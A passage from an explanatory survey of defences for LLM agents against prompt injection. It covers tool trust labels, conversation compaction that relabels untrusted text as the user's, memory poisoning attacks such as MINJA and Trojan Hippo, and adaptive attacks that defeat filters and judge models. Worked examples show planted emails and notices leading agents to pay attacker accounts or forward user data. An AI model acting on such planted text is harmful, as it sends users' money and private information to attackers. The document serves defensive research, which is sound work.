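| Labels on tools | 71 | 38 |
| Fixed rules that strip out text without reading it | 25 | 2 |
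| A second model that reads the text first | 0 | 2 |

Labels made almost no difference. The advertiser's script gets a valid credential for its own tool, so every tool on the page passes the origin check. The browser also sets the label when a script registers the tool, before the tool has returned any text.

Lee and colleagues deliberately blocked nothing, so their experiment tested labels as information for the agent rather than as part of an enforced policy. The result matters less for FIDES, which would attach a separate label to the returned text, than for designs that trust a tool's output because they trust the tool, as CaMeL does with some tools. The second model does not fully solve the problem either, because an attacker who knew its instructions got 15 of 16 hostile descriptions past it, usually after one rewrite, by moving the attack into the tool's name.

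Labels on tools can also expire too early. In another test, the browser removed a malicious tool when the agent moved to a new page. The attack success rate fell only from 80% to 70%, because the text the tool had returned was still in the conversation. The full defence, which also tied the labels on that text to the tool's lifetime, reduced the rate to zero.

### What a summary does to the user's request

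Text also loses its original label when the application rewrites the conversation. A model can read only a limited amount at once, so when a conversation gets too long, the application has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary, which developers call compaction. The summary mixes the user's requests with material from emails and web pages. If the application then labels the whole summary as the user's words, the untrusted material gets a trusted label.

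*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the work on graph memory, found that this happens routinely. In all 1,108 automatic compactions recorded in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, the application inserted the summary as a user message.

This undermines defences such as Progent, in which a model reads the user's request and writes a policy listing the tool calls the agent may make. Progent treats the latest user message as the request, but after compaction that message is the summary. Writing the policy only once, at the start, would avoid the problem, but the agent then finished a second task in only 7 of 60 sessions. It finished the second task in 41 of 60 when Progent wrote a new policy for each request, so Fei and colleagues tested that version.

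In 30 banking runs with a planted instruction, the policy that Progent wrote after compaction named the attacker's account 16 times. When the same kind of summary appeared as a tool result instead, the policy never named that account in 28 runs. The harm therefore depended on where the summary appeared as well as on its content.

A more worrying test had no planted instruction at all:

1. The user gives the landlord's account number and asks the agent what a notice says.
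2. The notice, which the attacker wrote, states a different account number as plain information.
3. The application compacts the conversation.
4. The user asks the agent to pay this month's rent.

The policy based on the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%). With a stronger policy-writing model, it did so in 59% of cases. Neither model's policies allowed the payment when written from the user's own words. An agent running under the summary-based policies completed the transfer to the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

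Better summaries would help only up to a point. The strongest summarising models flagged nearly every planted instruction, but a false account number looks just like a real one. Fei and colleagues proved a limit for any system that sees only the text and not who wrote it. Let p(real) be the probability that the system accepts a value from a genuine record, and p(forged) the probability that it accepts one from a forgery. Then

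p(real) − p(forged) ≤ TV

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two kinds of text differ statistically. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If an attacker copies the usual format and wording perfectly, TV is 0, and the system accepts forgeries exactly as often as genuine records.

Their remedy is to give the agent and the policy-writing model different inputs. The agent still reads the summary. The policy-writing model gets only the user's messages, which the application marks with a cryptographic tag on arrival and copies word for word. Before each new policy, a program called a gate checks that every message is present, unaltered and in order. If the check fails, the agent may make no tool calls. These are the results for 40 attacked AgentDojo runs:

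| Basis of the policy | What the agent read | Policies naming the attacker's account or address | Attacker's actions completed | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The summary | The summary, as a user message | 18 | 7 | 9 |
| The user's words, through the gate | The summary, as a user message | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| The user's words, through the gate | The summary, as a tool result | 0 | 0 | 19 |
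| The user's words, through the gate | The user's words only | 0 | 1 | 26 |
| The request, with no compaction | The full conversation | 1 | 2 | 27 |

The checks take less than half a millisecond per request, so the main burden is building the gate into an application. Fei and colleagues tested it on replayed sessions, not in a finished product. The gate treats pasted text as the user's own. It also offers no protection when the user lets a document supply a value, for instance by asking the agent to pay whatever account a notice gives.

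OpenAI's repair is simpler. Since 15 October 2026, the Codex component that reviews actions has attributed summaries to the assistant instead of the user. Fei and colleagues built a filter on the same principle. It worked as well as the gate within one running program, but it accepted old or altered messages that came back through a file the agent could write to. The next section covers further problems with files and memories that carry text between sessions.

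### The price of distrust

An obvious way to handle missing and mistaken labels is to treat everything as untrusted unless somebody has shown otherwise. *Trident* does this for every source, and nothing that happens during a task can change this. At the start of each task, it also treats anything the agent wrote in earlier tasks as untrusted.

The drawback is label creep, in which labels only become more restrictive until the agent can do very little. In an ordinary program, an untrusted condition stops having an effect when the program leaves the branch that depends on it. *Trident* points out that an agent has no equivalent point where the effect ends, because it decides what to do again after everything it reads. This is why the ordinary planner failed so many tasks in the FIDES tests, even with correct labels.

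Microsoft's release of FIDES limits label creep by hiding untrusted results in variables by default. But this requires a second model call whenever the agent has to process hidden text, and the agent has to work from summaries. A system can also ask the user whenever a policy would block an action, but overly strict labels would make it ask often.

Researchers have also suggested making labels less strict. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes labels that estimate how much each input influenced an output. These would reduce creep, but the estimates can be wrong, and an attacker could look for cases where they are too low. Microsoft is considering relaxing FIDES labels when the application compacts a conversation. This calls for caution, because in the compaction study, summaries kept a planted account number in 19 of 20 live Claude Code sessions.

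### An "unknown" label

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that postpones the labelling decision. If nobody has annotated a tool, the system labels its output "unknown". This label records which source lacks an annotation, and is not a middle level between trusted and suspicious. The agent can keep working with the data, and the missing annotation matters only when a policy needs it, for example before a payment.

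At that point, APPA runs a conversion procedure, called a cast, that the system's operator has registered for that kind of data. The cast assigns a definite label, which cannot be more permissive than a ceiling the operator has set. If no cast applies, APPA blocks the action. A company can therefore start with many unlabelled tools and add labels where blocked actions show they are needed.

Label creep remains a problem even with an unknown label. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that once a conversation's label is too restrictive for an action, no further reading can make the label permit it. APPA therefore lets an authority, which may be a person or a program, approve one exact call, or lets the agent open a temporary side conversation to read the untrusted material. The side conversation can return an answer in a fixed format, such as a number or a choice from a list, and APPA then discards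 the side conversation's text. If the operator has decided to accept such answers, the main conversation keeps its old label.

In 1,320 test runs with these protections, no attack succeeded, and the agent completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, depending on the model and the test. On simulated office tasks, one model completed 88% with the full system, 56.5% without side conversations and 35% without suggested remedies for blocked actions. Two configurations of FIDES completed 36% to 46% of the office tasks, and attacks on them succeeded 26% to 35% of the time. Kravchenko and colleagues set up those configurations themselves, and the FIDES policies left out several rules that the tasks were designed to test, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well FIDES could perform at its best.

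APPA still relies on people to describe tools accurately and to write correct casts. If the ceiling allows it, a cast that wrongly marks a stranger's text as trusted has the same effect as a wrong label from a tool author. If the cast uses a language model to judge the text, the text may influence the label.

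## How does memory poisoning turn untrusted text into trusted text?

A wrong label inside one task does harm only until the task ends, but long-term memory lets the harm continue into later tasks. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets text into the notes an agent carries between tasks, and the agent may act on it weeks later. By then the text also tends to look trustworthy, because the agent wrote the note itself.

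### Write, retrieve, act

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three stages:

1. The agent writes something to memory, usually in its own words.
2. In a later session, the application retrieves stored notes and adds them to the conversation. Some applications load everything at the start, while others search for notes that resemble the user's request.
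3. The model reads the notes along with the request and acts.

Agents write to memory for several reasons. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, list four:

- Something the agent reads tells it to remember a piece of information.
- The system message tells it to keep whatever seems useful.
- The application condenses a long conversation and saves the result.
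- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure.

In the last three cases, a model decides what is worth keeping, and usually nothing checks its choice before the note is stored. A check is at least possible at that point, because a memory manager selects what to store, whereas compaction within a task has to process the whole conversation (*Compaction Laundering*, 2026).

Suppose in one session the worker only asks for a summary of the week's email. The caterer's email includes the attacker's line about new bank details. The system correctly labels the email untrusted, and the agent makes no payment, so the monitor has nothing to block. At the end of the session the agent saves a few notes, one of which lists the attacker's account number as the caterer's.

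A month later the worker asks the agent to pay the caterer's next invoice. The application retrieves the note and loads it as background knowledge. The original email and its label aren't in this conversation, so the agent pays the attacker.

The note's label depends on how the memory handles labels. If the memory stores only text, the note has no label and the system falls back on its default. If the memory labels notes by author, the note counts as the agent's own. The rules in FIDES would mark it untrusted, but only if the memory saves and returns labels with the text.

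*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the problem as an unauthorised upgrade in authority, where an agent stores an outside observation and later treats it as user history, a preference or a confirmed procedure. As with compaction, removing text that looks like an instruction does not stop false statements that aren't phrased as instructions.

### How a remark becomes a fact

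Rewriting can also make a claim sound more certain than it was. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested Mem0 and LangMem, two memory products that use a language model to extract facts from conversations. Given a remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion to administrator, both products stored it as a plain fact about Alice's access rights in all ten trials. A simpler memory that kept the original wording never did.

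An agent that decided on access requests then granted Alice everything the false role covered. The claim's wording mattered more than its source. When Kwon gave five models a confident version of the claim directly, they generally granted 81% of Alice's requests, and attributing the claim to a user or to a forged official record usually made no difference. When the claim said Alice was "probably" an administrator, two models granted nothing and the others granted at most 40%.

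This can happen without an attacker. In another test, Alice really had been an administrator but had lost the role in a session the agent never saw. The agent still granted 69% of her requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem. Fei and colleagues cite similar work in which memory writers recorded permissions that nobody had given, even in runs with no attack.

Kwon's tests were small and hand-built, but they suggest that checking an agent's memory against a reliable record helps. The three models tested made no wrong grants when the agent could also consult a reliable staff directory. Similarly, a policy that relies on the vendor records protects the caterer's payment, whatever the agent's notes contain. But many of the things an agent remembers, such as a user's preferences, have no official record to check against.

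### Three laundering routes

Louck identifies three ways for text of untrusted origin to gain a trusted label in memory:

- **The agent's own summary.** The agent paraphrases the attacker's text, and the memory records the agent as the author. The caterer example works this way.
- **An echo through a trusted tool.** The agent might file the caterer's email in the company's document system and find it there later. If the memory trusts that system, it records the attacker's number as coming from a trusted tool.
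- **Manufactured corroboration.** The attacker puts the same number in an email, on a web page and in a shared document. A system that believes whatever several sources agree on may count these as independent confirmations.

Louck orders the labels from untrusted, through agent-written, to trusted. If D(x) is the label that a defence gives to a memory x, Louck calls the defence malleable when some sequence of these transformations, τ, achieves

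D(τ(x)) > D(x)

A poisoned memory ends up with more authority than it started with, although nobody trusted has approved the change. Louck exhaustively checked a small model of an agent's memory and showed that a defence is malleable if it relies on a memory's wording, or on a record of how the memory was derived that rewriting can break.

Experiments on eight language models gave results that fit this analysis:

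| Defence | Success of direct attacks | Success of laundered attacks, averaged over the three routes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Scoring how trustworthy the text looks | 0% | 68% |
| Tracking what each memory derives from | 0% | 47% |

Tracking derivation stopped manufactured corroboration but not the other two routes. In a smaller test with three models, Louck made the tracker refuse any action whose derivation was unclear. This reduced the success rate of attacks through summaries from 78% to zero. Attacks through echoes still succeeded 74% of the time, because the record pointed to a tool that really was trusted. The stricter rule also blocked every legitimate action with an unclear derivation.

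Louck also tested a stand-in for CaMeL and FIDES, and it did no better than no defence. *PerMIT* (2026) notes that this version treated all retrieved memory as trusted. The result therefore shows the risk of adding unlabelled memory to such a system, but doesn't show that every version of CaMeL or FIDES would fail. Louck's remedy, covered in a later section, fixes a memory's origin when the agent writes it.

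### What access the attacker needs

Early attacks assumed that the attacker had a good deal of access. In 2025, Dong, Xu and colleagues presented MINJA, an attack that an ordinary user can carry out on an agent whose memory several people share. The attacker asks questions that lead the agent to store a false association, for example that one patient's records are now under another patient's number. When a doctor later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves the attacker's exchange as an example to follow and looks up the wrong person.

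*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports that MINJA got false records into the agent's memory more than 95% of the time, and that the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on most datasets. But the attacker needs an account on the agent and a memory shared with the victim, and a stranger who emails someone's personal assistant has neither.

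In *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025), the attacker only has to give the agent a document. The attack plants invented records of past successes in the agent's memory, which the agent may imitate when it gets a similar task. The test memory held 100 harmless records and 10 malicious ones. Across 12 ordinary requests, the agent retrieved 48 records, of which 23 (47.9%) were malicious. The attack assumes that the agent will run code it finds in documentation, and in the experiment this code created all 110 records. Srivastava and He measured only what the agent retrieved, not what it did next.

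In *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026), the user is honest and the attacker can only plant text in content that the agent reads, such as an email. But the attacker knows the agent's system message, tools and type of memory. The planted text does nothing until the user mentions a sensitive subject such as tax or health. The agent then emails the attacker what the user said.

Piet and colleagues built an email assistant and tried it with four types of memory. For each type and each of five subjects, an automated search refined the attacker's email on one case, and they tested the result on four new ones. The agent went through 100 ordinary sessions between reading the email and hearing about the sensitive subject. The attack success rates were:

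| Type of memory | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 5% | 0% |
| A list of notes that the agent maintains | 85% | 15% |
| Facts extracted by Mem0 | 80% | 85% |
| A searchable store of past conversations | 85% | 80% |
| As much past conversation as the model can read at once | 100% | 60% |

The emails refined against GPT-5-mini also worked on the larger GPT-5, but less well, with success rates from 0% to 70%. Success also depended partly on chance. When Piet and colleagues shuffled the 100 ordinary sessions 20 times for the last type of memory, the attack succeeded in every case in 14 shuffles and much less often in the other six.

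Storing only the user's messages reduced the attack's success rate to 10% or less in the memory systems that allowed it, but the agent then forgot most of its own earlier answers. Piet and colleagues also mention that security researchers have demonstrated persistent attacks of this kind on ChatGPT and Gemini, and that the companies usually patched them soon afterwards.

### From storage to action

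A poisoned note does no harm unless the agent retrieves it and acts on it. Dash and colleagues measured these steps on two open agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B. Their attacker is an outsider who cannot see the memory and doesn't know which model the agent uses. The benchmark has 3,240 attacks of six kinds. For each kind, the table gives the share of attacks that reached memory and, among those, the share that influenced the agent in a later session:

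| What the attacker plants | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: influential once stored | Hermes: stored | Hermes: influential once stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An order to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| An order that takes effect when the user agrees to something | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| A message repeated until a summary includes it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
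| A false fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| An invented past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| A malicious step in a reusable procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

Dash and colleagues call the first figure for each agent the attack success rate, although it only measures how often the agent stored the text. Multiplying the two figures gives the share of attacks that worked from start to finish. For false facts, like the caterer's new account number, that share is about 0.5% on OpenClaw and 27% on Hermes.

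The gap comes largely from how the two agents use memory. Hermes saves memories more freely and loads them into the system message at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves notes only when it decides to search for them. The features that help an agent learn from experience also make it easier to poison. The exact rates may not carry over to other models. For email, Slack and web tasks, the researchers also gave the agent the planted text directly, marked as untrusted, instead of having it fetch the text.

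Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, held the agent constant and compared five memory systems. They joined AgentDojo tasks into long sequences, planted one piece of text in a tool result during the first task and followed it through the later ones. The share of later tasks in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal is

P(acts) = P(retrieves) × P(acts, given that it retrieves)

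These are the two factors for GPT-5.6-Luna on sequences from a single workplace, first with a basic attack and then with one that another model had refined for each memory system:

| Memory system | Basic attack: retrieves | Basic attack: acts once retrieved | Refined attack: retrieves | Refined attack: acts once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 89.8% | 23.4% | 93.4% | 47.1% |
| Graphiti | 33.4% | 23.2% | 30.6% | 30.4% |
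| Letta | 64.9% | 23.6% | 72.2% | 64.1% |
| Mem0 | 56.7% | 13.9% | 71.7% | 29.3% |
| Memora | 86.2% | 23.7% | 92.8% | 32.1% |

With the basic attack, the agent ignored the planted text at least three out of every four times it retrieved it. Refining the attack mostly changed what the agent did after retrieval. On Letta, for example, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 46.3% of later tasks, up from 15.3%.

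An agent that acts on the planted text may also store a record of what it did, which creates a new poisoned note. Yang and colleagues found notes created this way in all five systems, so deleting the original note may not be enough.

### When storing does not lead to acting

Researchers can easily mistake an agent that had no chance to carry out an attack for one that resisted it. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026), a document disguised as a company rule told the agent to copy outgoing email to an outside address. The user first asked the agent to save any company rules it found, and three sessions later asked it to draft a status email. Of 29 hosted models, 18 sent email to the attacker in at least one run, and seven of those did so in at least nine runs out of ten.

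GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 stored the attacker's address in most of their runs but never sent anything to it in 40 runs each. The user had asked only for a draft, and these models sent almost no email to anyone, so this was weak evidence of good judgement. When Leong supplied the content and asked them to send the message, GPT-5.4 copied in the attacker in all 20 runs, GPT-5.6-sol in five and Claude Haiku 4.5 in six.

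The content of the stored note seemed to matter. Across GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, the attack succeeded in 11 of the 17 runs where the note was a plain forwarding instruction. It never succeeded in the other 23 runs, where the agent had stored a warning, a reminder to verify the rule, or nothing containing the attacker's address. Leong simulated the tools, and the agent was certain to see the document, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often the attack would succeed in practice.

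### Competition from legitimate memories

Attacks also tend to succeed more often in an empty memory than in one already in use. Sunil and colleagues repeated MINJA on an agent that answers questions about medical records. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded in 62% of trials on GPT-4o-mini and 52.9% on Llama-3.1-8B. When the memory started with six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient, the rates fell to 6.67% and 0%.

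With GPT-4o-mini, genuine records displaced many of the false ones during retrieval. Llama-3.1-8B still accepted the false records almost every time but followed the correct examples. The test covered only one pair of patients, with 50 versions of the attack.

*MemoryDojo* supports the same conclusion. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 48 sessions of ordinary conversation, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta. But small rates add up over many tasks, and with Memora the agent carried out the attacker's goal at least once in 45% of the sequences.

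*Trojan Hippo* reports much higher success rates after 100 ordinary sessions, probably because the search had tuned each email to a particular subject. When the user raised that subject, the planted text was a good match. An existing note with the caterer's correct account number may not protect the payment either. It would compete with the false one, but Mem0 tries to resolve contradictions between old and new facts, so it might treat the attacker's number as an update and replace the real one.

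### What prompt-injection filters catch

Many defences against prompt injection scan incoming text for hidden commands. Dash and colleagues tested four of these defences against their memory attacks. They separated attacks with recognisable patterns, such as orders and repeated messages, from attacks that looked like plausible facts, past successes and procedures.

| Filter | Recognisable attacks caught | Plausible-looking attacks caught | Harmless text wrongly flagged |
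|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |
| CommandSans | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| PromptArmor | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |

PromptArmor, which uses a large language model as its judge, did best but still missed more than half of the plausible-looking attacks. Retraining PIGuard on memory attacks raised its score on plausible-looking attacks to 46.7%, but its score on recognisable attacks fell to 48.3%.

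A filter can also miss an attack because it checks the wrong input. Piet and colleagues point out that many defences inspect tool results, but stored notes often enter a later session through the system message, which developers train models to trust. In Leong's experiments with nine open models, filters on the user's request never received the malicious document, and two small classifiers that did receive it let it through every time.

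Stronger judges can do better when the text contains a command. Three leading models each flagged Leong's document in 50 out of 50 trials, with no false alarms on ten harmless documents. A false account number gives a judge much less evidence. Louck asked language models to rate stored items for maliciousness and tried different cut-offs for blocking them. A cut-off that allowed every legitimate action also let 25.9% of laundered attacks succeed, and the only one that stopped every attack also blocked every legitimate action.

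## How can a trusted model be turned against the agent?

Willison's quarantined model routinely reads hostile text, and the design assumes that an attacker may control it. Other defences depend on a language model that an attacker must not control. Even if that model has no tools, its answers decide what the agent reads, which labels apply or which calls the monitor allows. The harm a misled model can do depends on what it reads and on whether ordinary software limits the effect of its answer.

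### A model that screens incoming text

PromptArmor, the filter that did best in the memory tests by Dash and colleagues, is a general-purpose language model with a carefully written prompt. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptArmor*, describe how it works:

1. When a tool returns a result, the screening model reads it before the agent does.
2. The model decides whether the text contains an injected instruction. One clue is a request that doesn't match the user's task.
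3. If it finds one, the model copies out the injected part.
4. Ordinary code finds that part in the original and deletes it. The copy is often slightly inexact, so the code looks for the same words in the same order and allows any characters between them.

The filter model's output controls only what the code deletes. If an attacker gets the model to classify hostile text as harmless, the agent reads that text as if there were no filter. An attacker might also trick the model into marking genuine text for deletion, such as a warning about changed bank details. The damage is greater if the developer treats screened text as trusted, because any hostile text the filter misses is then trusted too.

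On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, an undefended agent running GPT-4.1 carried out 54.5% of the attacker's goals. When GPT-4.1 also screened the tool results, the agent carried out none, and the filter wrongly flagged only 0.56% of clean results. The same model was therefore much harder to fool as a filter than as an agent. Shi, Zhu and colleagues report that PromptArmor also withstood attacks designed to evade it.

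A later test contradicts this. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which an automated search for better attacks succeeded 93% of the time against PromptArmor, this time with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The search also succeeded 83% of the time against DataFilter, the testers' own competing filter.

### What happens when attackers adapt

The gap between those results is typical. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They argued that testing against a fixed list of known attacks is weak evidence of security, because a real attacker who fails will change the text and try again.

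For each defence they chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work. Some attacks were automated and used the outcome of each attempt to improve the next. They also ran a public contest with more than 500 participants. These are the success rates of the automated attacks:

| Type of defence | Defence | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% for each |
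| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ, Circuit Breakers | 100% for each |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% for each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden test | Data Sentinel | the attack got past it in every case |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

RPO and Circuit Breakers address jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content out of the model. The other ten defences address prompt injection. Fixed attacks on AgentDojo had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and a reported 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign.

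MELON is a defence that runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise the tool results. If the same tool call appears in both runs, it was probably prompted by the tool results, so MELON flags it. An attacker who knows this can evade the check by writing text that takes effect only in the first run.

The detectors failed because many of the successful injections looked like routine office procedure, and a detector strict enough to catch them would also flag a lot of legitimate text. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

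The conditions favoured the attackers, who had plenty of computing power and, when attacking a detector, could see its confidence score after each attempt. The tests also differed between defences, so the percentages can't be used to rank them. None of the twelve defences enforces a policy on labelled data, as CaMeL and FIDES do. On a smaller set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded every time, so the automated results do not show the worst case.

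### A model that judges actions

A judge model checks whether a proposed tool call fits the user's task. Its verdict determines whether the call runs, so an attacker who misleads the judge can get a harmful call approved.

Unlike a text filter, a judge sees the proposed action, so it can flag a payment to an unfamiliar account even if the email behind it looked innocent. But the designer has to choose how much else the judge reads. If it reads the whole conversation, it reads the same hostile text as the planner. If it reads only the user's request and the proposed call, the attacker's text can still reach it through the call's arguments, such as the body of a message. It also can't verify the account number in that case, because the worker's request doesn't show which one is right.

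Nasr and colleagues warn that inputs can be tuned to fool models that rate other models' outputs, and they checked all their own successful attacks by hand. Chen and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if three judge models, each run three times, all rated it successful. This rule matched human labels on all 1,024 outputs they checked, but the attacks were designed to mislead the agent's model, not the judges.

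Some attacks would be hard for any judge to detect. Chen and colleagues examined 140 successful attacks from a large test of realistic agent tasks. The injections often presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task, and in 75 cases the agent also finished the user's task. A judge that checks whether the agent has abandoned its task would find nothing wrong in those cases.

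Christodorescu and colleagues suggest checking a model's decisions against reliable information from outside the model. Their example, SkillFence, uses a person's browsing history and installed apps to correct a voice assistant when it misidentifies the service the person wants. For the caterer's invoice, the check could use the company's vendor records.

### A model that decides which labels to drop

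Some designs limit label creep by having a model estimate which parts of the prompt influenced an output, then ignoring the labels of the rest. This model has to read hostile text, and its estimate determines the label the monitor relies on.

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, found a way to make most of its mistakes harmless. Their system divides the conversation into regions, each with its own label, and handles each step like this:

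1. A screener chooses the set R of regions that are relevant to the agent's next action. The screener is either a second language model or a small classifier. The classifier uses attention scores, which measure how strongly each part of a text affects a model's output.
2. Ordinary code joins the labels of those regions: ℓ = ⊔ ℓᵢ for all i in R.
3. The code hides every region whose label is more restrictive than ℓ. Region j stays visible only if ℓⱼ ⊑ ℓ.
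4. The agent reads what is left and proposes a tool call. If the policy does not allow that call with the label ℓ, the system asks the user.

Suppose the attacker's line in the caterer's email causes the screener to classify the email as irrelevant. The label stays trusted, but step 3 hides the email, so the agent never receives the new account number. If the screener classifies the email as relevant, the agent reads it, the label becomes untrusted and the payment needs the user's approval. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the screener's mistakes cannot break security, although they can keep information from the agent or cause needless approval requests.

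Security does not depend on the classifier, which was right only 81% of the time on test data. RTBAS stopped every AgentDojo attack that violated its policies and reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by less than 2%.

Hostile text still has some influence. With two integrity values and two confidentiality values, the screener gives the agent one of four possible views of the conversation, and an attacker may be able to affect which one. For instance, an attacker who makes all untrusted text seem irrelevant might keep the agent from seeing a genuine warning sent by an outside bank. RTBAS also depends heavily on its labels, because it treats any unlabelled region as trusted and public.

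In *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues also keep only the labels of inputs that influenced the output. Zhong and colleagues describe the method as a search for the smallest set of documents that leads to a similar output. The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of documents, and even a faster version typically needs 16 to 64 extra model calls. In tests with an agent, the method's labels were better than the model's own predicted labels in more than 85% of cases.

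To be secure, this kind of design has to make sure that the output came from the inputs whose labels it kept. Better estimates alone don't guarantee this. If the planner reads the caterer's email and a model wrongly estimates that the email had no influence, the attacker's account number gets a trusted label.

### A model that writes the rules

A policy-writing model has the most power of all, because the monitor enforces whatever rules it writes. In Progent, which Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe, each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. The monitor blocks any call that no rule allows. Progent could handle the caterer's email as follows:

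1. The policy-writing model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions. It writes rules that let the agent read Jane's email and reply to her.
2. The agent reads the email.
3. The policy-writing model decides whether the rules may need to change. At this point it sees the request and the tool call but not the email.
4. If they may, the model reads the email and proposes new rules, such as one that allows a payment to the caterer.

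The weakness is in step 4, where the attacker can use the inserted line to argue for a rule that allows payments to the attacker's account. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for this, noting that hostile tool results may cause an update to relax the policy.

The revised version of Progent has a safeguard that doesn't depend on a language model. It uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. The solver checks whether a proposed policy P′ satisfies

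A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent automatically applies a new policy that allows nothing the old one refused. If the new policy allows any call that the old one refused, Progent holds it for approval. Hostile text therefore cannot widen the rules unnoticed, however badly it misleads the model.

But the solver cannot distinguish a good expansion from a bad one. A rule for paying the caterer and a rule for paying the attacker both allow something new, so the result depends on who approves expansions:

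- If Progent refuses them all, the caterer's bill goes unpaid.
- If Progent accepts them all, the solver gives no protection here. Shi, He and colleagues used this setting in their main tests to imitate a careless user, so those results depend on the model's judgement.
- If a person decides, that person has to notice that the account number is wrong. Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so there would be time to look at each one.

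Even a narrower policy can help an attacker. Suppose the first policy allows payments to any account, and the email then leads the model to allow payments only to the attacker's account. The solver accepts this change because it removes permissions. The monitor now blocks payments to the caterer's real account, and the agent gets Progent's standard error message, which includes advice to try other arguments. The first policy already allowed payments to the attacker, but the new rules make the agent more likely to send one. The solver's guarantee is therefore much more useful when the first policy is strict.

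### Rules written before the agent reads anything

Conseca avoids this problem by never showing tool results to the model that writes its policy. In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) give that model the user's request, the tool documentation and any other context the developer declared trusted. The model writes the policy once and gives a plain-language reason for each rule so that a person can check it. Ordinary code enforces the policy. An injection that arrives during the task may mislead the planner but cannot change the rules. *Trident* keeps tool results from its policy-writing model for the same reason.

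Tsai and Bagdasarian tested a prototype of Conseca on 20 file and email tasks. The agent completed 12 on average, compared with 14 without a policy and none under a fixed policy that banned all changes. They also planted an email that told the agent to forward messages about security flaws. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

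That exception shows a limitation that Conseca shares with CaMeL. Rules written before anyone has read the email allow either too much or too little. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge this limitation and give an example similar to the caterer one, a request to carry out the tasks in a manager's email.

Conseca also depends on the developer to choose which context to trust. The prototype trusts email addresses and file names. Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that an email address can be long enough to contain an instruction, and the same is true of a file name. If the user has saved an attachment from the attacker, the attacker may have chosen its name. Mistakenly labelling that one name as trusted would then pass hostile text to the model that writes the rules.

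A second request in the same conversation raises a further problem. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to comment on an issue in a software project, then asks for a summary of that issue. Clearing the conversation before the model writes a new policy is secure, but the agent loses what it has learned. Keeping the conversation exposes the model to untrusted text as it writes the policy. One solution is the gate that Fei and colleagues built for compacted conversations, which passes only the user's own messages to the policy-writing model.

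### Models trained to resist

This matters less if training can make models very hard to mislead, and there has been a lot of progress. Chen and colleagues compiled results for attacks on AgentDojo that could try up to 800 versions of the planted text. The attacks succeeded in 86.0% of cases against GPT-5.2 and 11.3% against the later GPT-5.5. The two models ran with different reasoning settings, but that can hardly explain the whole difference. In a separate test on banking tasks, with a different attack budget, the rate for Claude Opus 4.7 was 14.3%. But progress has been uneven, and attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro still succeeded in 90.0% of cases.

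Chen and colleagues developed SecPO, a training method that is public, unlike the companies' methods. It improves on Meta-SecAlign, one of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. Both methods show the model a text with an injection and two possible answers, then make the answer that does the user's task more likely and the one that follows the injection less likely.

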